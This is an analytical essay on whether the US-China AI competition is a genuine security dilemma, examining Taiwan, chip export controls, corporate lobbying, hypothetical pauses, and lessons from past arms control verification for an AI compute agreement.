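The American realist Randall Schweller has argued since the 1990s that states arm because some of their rivals are revisionist, or may be. If every state wanted only to keep what it had, and all of them knew it, they would have little to fear. He therefore disagrees with the many people who call any rivalry in which both sides keep arming a security dilemma. If one side is revisionist, the conflict is real and reassurance fails, because that side isn't acting out of fear and will use any concession to get more of what it wants.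 Schweller returned to the subject in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism* (2010), a reply to a critic.

The Chinese political scientist Shiping Tang strictly defines a security dilemma as having three essential parts: anarchy, no intention on either side to threaten the other, and a build-up of power that includes some means of attack. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) quotes his description of two such states, which fear each other because neither can be sure of the other's present or future intentions. Tang calls a state malign if it seeks power by deliberately threatening others. Merely wanting power doesn't make a state malign, since he thinks all states want it.

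The United States and China clearly meet two of these conditions, because no authority stands above them and both have large forces that can attack. The condition about intentions is harder to judge, because a government may want only security on one issue but want to change the existing order on another. It therefore makes more sense to apply the test to parts of the rivalry than to the whole.

Some realists reject such a strict definition. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato argues that great powers constantly face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, proving that neither country is malign would give little hope of ending the race. Schweller's objection is also limited, because a revisionist government that reassurance can't change may still accept a deal that benefits both sides.

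### What each government wants

The clearest conflict of aims is over Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons and opposes any attempt to change its status by force. Dodge and Hochberg cite Chinese planning for an invasion as evidence that Beijing's goals are fundamentally at odds with American ones. Tang's test is whether a state deliberately threatens others, whatever its reasons. China deliberately threatens Taiwan, though its leaders would say they want to recover lost territory. Better communication wouldn't settle the dispute, because each government already knows what the other wants.

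The dispute over Taiwan would exist without AI. But the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

A government can be revisionist about one island without wanting to dominate the world. Dodge and Hochberg think China's aims go much further, partly because Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. They see the proposal as an attempt to write the rules and slow down the leader. They may be right about the motive, but the American government also wants to write the rules. Its AI Action Plan, published a few days before Li's proposal, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that, according to the plan, the country with the largest AI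 industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

Leaders on both sides have made sweeping statements about AI. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Donald Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An analyst who takes Xi's order as proof of revisionist aims should read Trump's slogan the same way. Or both leaders may mostly have been trying to get their own officials and companies to work harder.

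Other American statements express fear more than ambition. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the military must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which may not do quite what its users intend. Mearsheimer's theory predicts that a government will seek dominance because it fears being dominated, though its rival would still see it seeking dominance.

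American strategy documents don't settle what the United States wants. The first Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China as one of the main revisionist challengers, while the 2025 version emphasised economic competition. Dodge and Hochberg quote the 2026 National Defense Strategy as saying that "a decent peace" is possible on terms that favour Americans but that China could accept. They think the claim has no substance, because Beijing will decide for itself whether to accept such a peace. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined "winning" as a world that runs on American technology. This commercial goal sounds less threatening than military dominance, but a country that depended on American chips and models would have reason to fear losing them in a crisis.

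Even on the mildest reading, the two governments' aims conflict, because both could be secure but only one can be first. The conflict is limited if being second is tolerable, but very serious if the leader would gain a decisive advantage. American forecasts about superintelligence therefore strongly influence how dangerous China appears. In an essay excerpted by the Lowy Institute, the technology writer Dan Wang is sceptical of a decisive advantage because of what he knows about China's technological path.

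Military programmes are weak evidence of what a country wants. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Drones that could help defend Taiwan could also attack ships off the Chinese coast, and a Chinese planner has to consider both uses. Either country would probably build such weapons even if it wanted only security.

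The same is true of spying. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, roughly four of which were successfully breached. Dodge and Hochberg contrast this with Li's proposal for global rules, made three months earlier. The campaign shows that Beijing will use American AI against foreign targets. But security-seeking states also spy on their rivals, and the United States does so on a large scale.

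### Superintelligence or adoption

China could want to lead in AI without racing to build superintelligence. Its economic planning agency compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and its main national policy, AI Plus, aims to get industries and public services to use AI. The State Council's plan of August 2025 targets more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits China only to "explore development paths" towards it.

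Chinese AI companies have also raised and promised less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba has promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for AI and cloud computing. OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion for their Stargate data centres, although they have been slow to spend it. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state effort to build AGI on the American model would require.

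Chinese companies and scientists don't all have the same goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap in which AGI was a step towards superintelligence. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models bigger will produce AGI. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think a truly general AI must be able to act in the physical world. A Chinese project based on this view might spend its money on robots and would be hard to compare with an American one.

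Analysts give two explanations for China's emphasis on adoption. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. On this view, Beijing doesn't want the race that Americans fear. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on scale because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If scarcity is the main reason, supporters of export controls could say that the controls are working, and China might start racing once it has enough chips.

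Public documents also can't rule out a secret programme. A large one would be hard to hide because it would need so many chips and engineers, but Beijing might expand a small one quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a trillion-yuan AI investment plan by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both suggest that the government considers AI strategically important, but they aren't good evidence of a rush to superintelligence. A government worried about trade secrets or arrests abroad would give the same travel advice.

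On the evidence available in 2026, the Chinese government is competing for leadership in AI, and some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with much less money than their American rivals. There is little sign of a state race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches much the same conclusion, and adds that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But this evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. The Transformer article draws on a study that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* also relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

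### Chip controls and countermeasures

In a security dilemma, each side should take steps in reaction to the other. American fears of losing an AI race date from China's 2017 plan, according to Transformer. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them.

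American officials saw the chip controls as defensive, but the controls don't fit Herz's account of the security dilemma, in which a state frightens its neighbours only as a side effect of protecting itself. They protect the United States only by holding China back, so the harm to China is the purpose. An American official could say that denying a rival a weapon isn't a threat, but a Chinese official could reasonably see the controls as a deliberate effort to keep China weak, which is close to what Tang means by "malign".

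China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, the following year. This effort grew after the controls. In May 2024 the government launched a third round of the fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together. In April 2025 Xi told party leaders that China must become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software. The controls also gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers that might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Sacks made a similar argument for letting China buy some American chips.

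Washington can learn little about China's aims from this reaction. Suppose Washington thinks China is equally likely to be revisionist or security-seeking. Suppose also that a revisionist China would be 95 per cent likely to respond to the controls with a drive for self-reliance, and a security-seeking China 90 per cent likely, since no government likes to depend on a rival that has just cut off its supplies. Seeing the drive should then raise Washington's estimate of the chance that China is revisionist from 50 to only 51 per cent. American officials who treat the drive as proof of hostile aims are making the mistake that Butterfield described, because they overlook how the controls appear to China.

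By December 2024, each government was deliberately exploiting the other's dependence. On 3 December, the day after Washington tightened the controls again, Beijing retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have uses in electronics and weapons.

DeepSeek released its R1 model the following month, on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, as he had promised during his campaign. The Stargate partners announced their plans on 21 January, six days before alarmed investors wiped about $589 billion off Nvidia's market value. The timing makes it unlikely that R1 provoked either move. It did give the administration an argument for a policy it had already chosen, and Sacks then cited it as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

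American policy on chips then went back and forth. In April 2025 Washington stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. In May it dropped a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports to much of the world, two days before the rule was due to take effect. That summer it let H20 sales resume, but by then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. The renewed supply wasn't very reassuring, since Washington could stop it again. Washington later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently either.

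American companies have also accused Chinese ones of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation may be true, but it also supports Anthropic's long-held position that export controls should be stricter.

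Dodge and Hochberg see conduct of this kind as evidence that China exploits American openness. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, use it to argue that racing ahead is partly self-defeating. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Copying has also gone both ways between American and Chinese companies. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to find out how DeepSeek had achieved its results. These are ordinary ways for companies to compete, but governments may see them as signs of national intentions.

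The United States imposed another restriction on 16 November 2026, a rule on overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't resolve the dispute. China had some leverage, since its suspension of the mineral export ban was due to expire later that month. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a restrained response. Xi met Trump's plane in Shenzhen two days after the rule, and Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions within the American administration. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing needed to stop the controls from escalating and would try to work with friendlier American officials to do so.

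Beijing seems to have distinguished between Trump and the people around him, which allowed it to respond more calmly than if it had assumed the worst and treated the rule as proof of American hostility. That calm depends on who is in office. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but he had two years left as president, and Democrats in the incoming Congress wanted stricter chip controls.

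### Competition and politics at home

Some of the race would exist without China. The best evidence is that in 2023, when few Americans thought any Chinese chatbot was close to ChatGPT, Google, Anthropic and others still hurried to release competing products. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* concludes that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies, and that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one.

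Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race that the idea of China racing to reach superintelligence and dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Wire China likewise calls the race to AGI a powerful but misleading narrative. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that the idea of an AI cold war comes largely from securitisation, the practice of treating a subject as a matter of national security. The paper attributes this to officials and policy commentators who see the military uses of AI as decisive.

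Companies have often cited competition with China when seeking government money or looser rules. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when Facebook was facing regulation over a privacy scandal. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

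Companies with opposite interests both argue that the United States must win the AI race with China. Anthropic says the country should keep advanced chips from China to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. Officials who accept that there is a race must therefore still decide how to respond, and lobbying can influence their decision. Politicians in both parties also use the argument. Republican Senator Ted Cruz used it to oppose European-style regulation, and Democratic Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a country that falls behind China in AI will fall behind everywhere.

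People who profit from a claim may still believe it, and it may be true. Members of the Biden administration privately told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. They had no product to sell, and their fear shaped policy whether or not it was well founded. Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" fits the claim that the Chinese state is already racing to superintelligence, but not the wider rivalry, which includes real disputes over Taiwan, chips and military power.

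A false belief in a race might also become true. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, so talk of a race "manufactures" a security dilemma. Some evidence that each country's actions look aggressive to the other comes from a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan, about global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

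There is less evidence that the talk has changed what Beijing does. The State Council published AI Plus a month after the American plan, but Sheehan thinks the policy closely matches how Chinese leaders had imagined AI six years earlier. The five-year plan of March 2026 was still cautious about AGI. So far, the Chinese government has reacted much more to the loss of chips than to American speeches. A longer period of American racing could change that, especially if Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage.

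### If one side slowed down

No one has seen either country hold back for long enough to learn how the other would respond. ChinaTalk expects that if American companies paused, Chinese companies would also slow down but could still catch up with what the Americans had already done.

Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and keep pace by following, but would advance at half that speed with no one to follow. They could catch up during a six-month American pause. If the pause lasted a year, they would end it three months ahead, measured at the normal American pace. If a shortage of chips cut their independent speed to a quarter, they would be only six weeks ahead. These numbers are invented, although the six-month gap is within the range AISI estimated for cyber skills. They suggest that the United States would lose its lead in a short pause but not fall far behind, and that a long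 pause would be riskier.

Beijing would probably not order its companies to stop too unless it had agreed to. Spreading AI through the economy doesn't depend on what American companies are building, and Gao Wen's remark that development is paramount suggests little enthusiasm for a pause. American restraint might still affect how hard China pushed towards AGI. A pause that left the chip controls in place would look to Beijing like an attempt to preserve the American lead, as its reaction to Amodei's essay showed. Lifting the controls would be a more convincing sign of good will, but it would also let Chinese companies advance faster if a shortage of chips is holding them back.

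If China slowed down first, American companies would still compete with each other. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading companies change places in the rankings every month. The main effect would be political, because opponents of regulation would lose their best argument. Washington could then regulate American companies without much fear of being overtaken. It might also use the larger lead to seek the dominance its leaders talk about, and Beijing would have to consider that risk before slowing down.

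### Which parts are a security dilemma

| Part of the rivalry | Best description | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Conflict of aims | Each government understands the other's goal and opposes it |
| First place in AI | Conflict of aims, limited if second place is safe | Only one country can lead |
| Military AI | Largely a security dilemma | Either side would build these weapons for defence, and both can use them to attack |
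| Chip controls and retaliation | Mixed | Fear drives much of it, but each side harms the other on purpose |
| The American companies' race to AGI | Neither | They compete with each other for customers, investors and prestige |
| China's adoption policy | Neither | Its main goals are economic and domestic |

The classification of military AI is the least certain. If China develops autonomous weapons mainly to take Taiwan, they belong to the conflict of aims, and American reassurance about their other uses would achieve little. The classification of the chip controls could also change. If Washington could tell where the chips went, it might be able to limit the controls to military uses, and China would then have less reason to see them as an attempt to keep it weak.

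Schweller's objection is therefore strong on Taiwan and weaker on frontier AI, where the American government has stated its wish for dominance more openly than the Chinese government has. His argument also has little bearing on the competition between American companies, the part of the race that most directly speeds up AGI development. Congress could slow those companies by law without an agreement with Beijing. Many members refuse because they expect China to take advantage, so the companies' race is hard to stop without some assurance about what China would do, even though China did little to start it.

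## Whether agreements can be checked, and what past arms control shows

The United States and China can't rely on each other's promises to slow down, but they wouldn't have to if each could see what the other was doing. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, is therefore most useful between rivals who distrust each other. A government that would notice cheating at once and could respond in time doesn't need to know whether its rival is security-seeking or revisionist. Verification could in principle offer a way out of the security dilemma, but states have mostly armed without agreed limits.

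### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states make so few arms control agreements, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting the other side look. But inspectors see other things too. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or outbuild the state it has inspected.

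Coe and Vaynman's model has a state B that might arm in secret and a state A that watches it. In each round, a secret effort by B succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, A detects it with probability τ. Let G be what B would gain by arming, k the cost of trying, S what the two sides save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, and δ the weight that B puts on the next round. An agreement can deter B from cheating if

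δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most that A can offer B for keeping the agreement, multiplied by the chance that A detects a breach. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The more likely a secret effort is to succeed in each round, the higher A's chance of detecting it must be. For example, if S is 2, G is 5, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, A needs a 31 per cent chance of detection when the effort has a 20 per cent chance of success in each round, 56 per cent when the chance of success is 30 per cent, and 91 per cent when it is 40 per cent.

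Inspection also has to be safe for B. Suppose A would be tempted to exploit what it learned from inspections if they improved its prospects in a conflict by more than 10 per cent. If inspections good enough to deter B would improve A's prospects by 5 per cent, the two can make a deal. If the improvement would be 15 per cent, no level of inspection suits both.

Coe and Vaynman find that when inspection exposes nothing of military value, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and never requires perfect monitoring. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a breach at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This result counts against the view that the prospect of a decisive advantage rules out an agreement on AI. But it assumes that restraint doesn't make A slower to respond. After two years without training frontier models,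 a country might have lost engineers to other work, and would need time to restart.

Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is their most striking example of the danger of inspection. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service. That service was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

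Coe and Vaynman go too far when they write that the United States and Iraq would have avoided war without this problem. Washington also had other reasons to remove Saddam. But the case shows that a government may refuse inspectors even when it is not cheating. If Beijing refused to let Americans into its data centres, they could infer little from the refusal alone about what was inside.

American governments have refused inspection too. In an appendix to the article, Coe and Vaynman describe a 1984 dispute within the US government over a chemical weapons treaty. The Defense Department wanted inspectors to have unrestricted access to all military and government sites. The State Department, the intelligence agencies and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, because the Soviet Union would have had the same access to American sites. At other times, the United States proposed inspections that it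 would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and be blamed.

### How rare arms control has been

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare", though they don't count agreements. They study the American confrontation with Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and the problem of inspection obstructed agreement in all of them. The percentage measures the size of the arms races, not the share of failed negotiations that broke down over inspection.

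Still, the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and no agreement limited most of that spending. History therefore supports the prediction that the United States and China will fail to agree on AI.

Most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. Coe and Vaynman suggest that this is because satellites and electronic communications let a state watch its rival without the rival's permission. If so, arms control has been rare partly because states lacked the means to check compliance, and better means would make more agreements possible.

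### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why some technologies are easier to control than others. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 technologies by how easily an outsider can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use it. The first property determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second determines how many other secrets they might see. A few technologies changed category over time.

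| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and tanks. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material. Inspectors need close access, but states can tolerate it | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites and biotechnology. The "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail |

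Nuclear power stations and bomb programmes use much of the same equipment, so inspectors have to go inside to tell them apart. States accept this because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would show that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

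Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart during the Cold War. In the 1960s, American intelligence could distinguish Soviet scientific satellites from military ones fairly easily. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans would not accept the inspections that could have settled the matter. Bad relations alone don't explain the failure, because the two countries signed an agreement limiting missiles in 1979, during the same period of hostility.

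In their 2025 paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. Inspectors of AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. AI may also make existing agreements harder to check. An inspector can recognise a warship partly because it has to carry a crew, but a self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship.

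These objections are strong against an agreement that allows civilian AI and bans military AI, but weaker against one that treats both alike. If two countries agreed not to train any model above a certain size, an inspector would not have to know whether a model was meant for hospitals or for the army. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman describe a similar possibility from the years between the world wars. The great powers could not limit tanks and military trucks because civilian factories could quickly switch to making them. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easy to check, but it would have meant giving up civilian cars and lorries too. A limit on all frontier AI would also be easier to check, but would mean giving up civilian benefits. It would not solve the other problem, that inspectors in a data centre might see other secrets.

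The evidence for the dead zone is also fairly thin. Only five of the cases fall into it, and one of those produced a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, because states would have had little reason to limit them. In 2025 they described AI as that kind of technology. Their historical evidence is therefore about drones and satellites, and applies to AI only by analogy.

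Their own alternative, a cartel to make military AI recognisable, has the same difficulty. It could include regular audits of military AI systems and monitoring of development sites. Such audits would reveal at least as much as the inspections they expect states to refuse.

### Five agreements

Opponents of an AI agreement often cite the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet biological weapons programme, while supporters prefer to cite the naval treaties and the Cold War missile agreements. The five main cases differ both in how the parties checked compliance and in how well they complied.

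| Agreement | Main terms | How the parties checked | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles (1919) | A German army of 100,000, with no air force, tanks or submarines | Allied inspectors in Germany until 1927 | Germany evaded the limits in secret, then rejected them openly in 1935 |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with less for France and Italy | Each country's own intelligence | Largely kept until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
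| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No development, production or stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | A freeze on missile launchers, and missile defences at no more than two sites each | Satellites and other intelligence | Mostly kept, but Moscow built a forbidden radar. Washington left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
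| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, then intelligence | Both sides destroyed their missiles. Washington accused Moscow of a breach in 2014, and the treaty ended in 2019 |

Poor inspection was not the main reason the **Versailles** limits on German arms failed. British and French officials thought the intrusive Allied supervision of Germany had worked, and in the 1920s the British worried about how to check German compliance as the Allies withdrew it. In 1935 Hitler announced that Germany was rearming, so the violation was known without inspection, but the Allies did not stop him. The treaty is good evidence that a resentful state will break limits that the victors imposed on it and no longer enforce, but it is weaker evidence about an agreement that both sides wanted.

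The **Washington Naval Treaty** needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Small excesses in tonnage were harder to spot but mattered little. The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because they could have revealed that its military stores were dangerously low. France would then have stopped believing that Britain could defend it against Germany.

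Some historians say states chose to limit battleships because they wanted to restrict offensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence of this in the records of the conferences and of the British and American governments and found little. Each country tended to claim that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. The treaty saved money on battleships for more than a decade, but competition continued in other weapons, and Japan left when its politics changed. A similar agreement on AI might cap the largest training runs and shift competition to smaller ones.

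Both sides of the argument about AI can cite the **Biological Weapons Convention**. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme, which shows both that governments may break a treaty they have signed and what can happen when the treaty has no way of catching them. Even after the programme came to light, the United States opposed routine inspections in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence research. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone and treat the convention as a flawed exception that supports their argument.

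SALT I succeeded in 1972, eight years after the superpowers had failed to agree on a similar freeze. In 1964 Washington wanted inspectors at Soviet missile and space sites, and Moscow refused. By 1972 neither side needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the missiles also helped. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets stood on large, well-known launch pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. Governments had made these changes for military and engineering reasons, not to help arms control.

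SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides went on to add thousands of warheads. A cap on the computing used to train AI would have the same weakness if developers could get more capability out of each unit of computing. Even when one side detected a violation, correcting it could take years. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and took the radar down.

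The **INF Treaty** is the best evidence that rivals can design inspection to protect their secrets. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not safely allow the same on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed permanent access to a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to accept inspection, after deciding that their generals opposed it mostly to hide waste and incompetence, which was embarrassing but not dangerous. Both sides signed knowing that inspectors might miss some cheating.

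Detecting a violation does not guarantee a response, as Versailles and the Krasnoyarsk radar show. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank that Gray co-founded, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process, and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. This is a real danger when the response would be a major undertaking, such as a war or building a new generation of missiles. The danger may be smaller with AI, because American companies would be eager to resume training as soon as they had an excuse. They might even have reason to exaggerate the evidence against China.

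### States sign what they can check

We can't infer directly from this record how often an AI agreement would hold, because states choose which agreements to sign. If they sign mostly when cheating is easy to detect, compliance with existing treaties will be better than it would be with a treaty where cheating is harder to detect. Battleships and missile silos are among the easiest weapons to count, so the success of agreements limiting them is weak evidence that an AI agreement would hold. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this bias by including technologies on which negotiations failed, but they still can't account for negotiations that nobody thought worth starting.

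States also tend to sign treaties giving up weapons they don't much want. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. States sign to gain an advantage too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that the Nixon administration wanted the ABM Treaty to bring disarmament, a more stable balance of power, and an advantage over the Soviet Union. An agreement that each side kept for its own reasons may have changed their behaviour less than it seems.

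Selection can also make the past look too discouraging, because many proposals failed for reasons that had nothing to do with inspection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two rivals must be open to some deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one, and doubts that today's nuclear powers are. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. According to research that Hatz reviews, Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Better inspectors would not have saved it. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

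Political conditions can also change quickly, for better or worse. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network. But in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in inspections and information exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that the parties had already abandoned three other agreements that had made the competition in Europe more predictable. A government can shut down a system that depends on inspectors by sending them home, but satellites keep working.

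### What a rival could observe in AI

An AI model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, so inspectors cannot count models in satellite images the way they count missile silos. But making a frontier model takes large amounts of equipment and electricity, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement begin with the hardware.

| What to observe | What it reveals | What it misses | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
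|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | How much new computing power a country could have | Where the chips go and what they do | Few factories make advanced chips, but Washington and Beijing have no shared register |
| Large data centres | Where computing power is concentrated | Small or well-hidden sites, and what the machines are doing | Usable now, with satellites and public records |
| Power use | Whether a site is busy, and roughly how large it is | The purpose of the work | Rough estimates are possible from outside. Accurate ones need meters on site |
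| Training runs | How much computing goes into a particular model | Work on machines outside the system | Unproven against a government that controls the machines |
| Tests of models | What a model can do and how it behaves | Models that the developer doesn't hand over | In regular use with willing companies, but not between rivals |

Large training runs are easier to detect because they need many chips and a lot of power. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A developer would need about 290,000 chips to reach the limit in 100 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a large town. A rival would have a good chance of noticing such a site but might not know what the machines were doing.

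But a fixed limit would not stay useful for long. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. After two years, about 32,000 chips drawing 45 megawatts could train a model as capable as one that had needed 400 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres are that big. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would open more sites and commercial secrets to inspectors. A cap on computing is therefore likely to work for only a few years, unless the parties also restrict research on better methods, which is much harder to detect.

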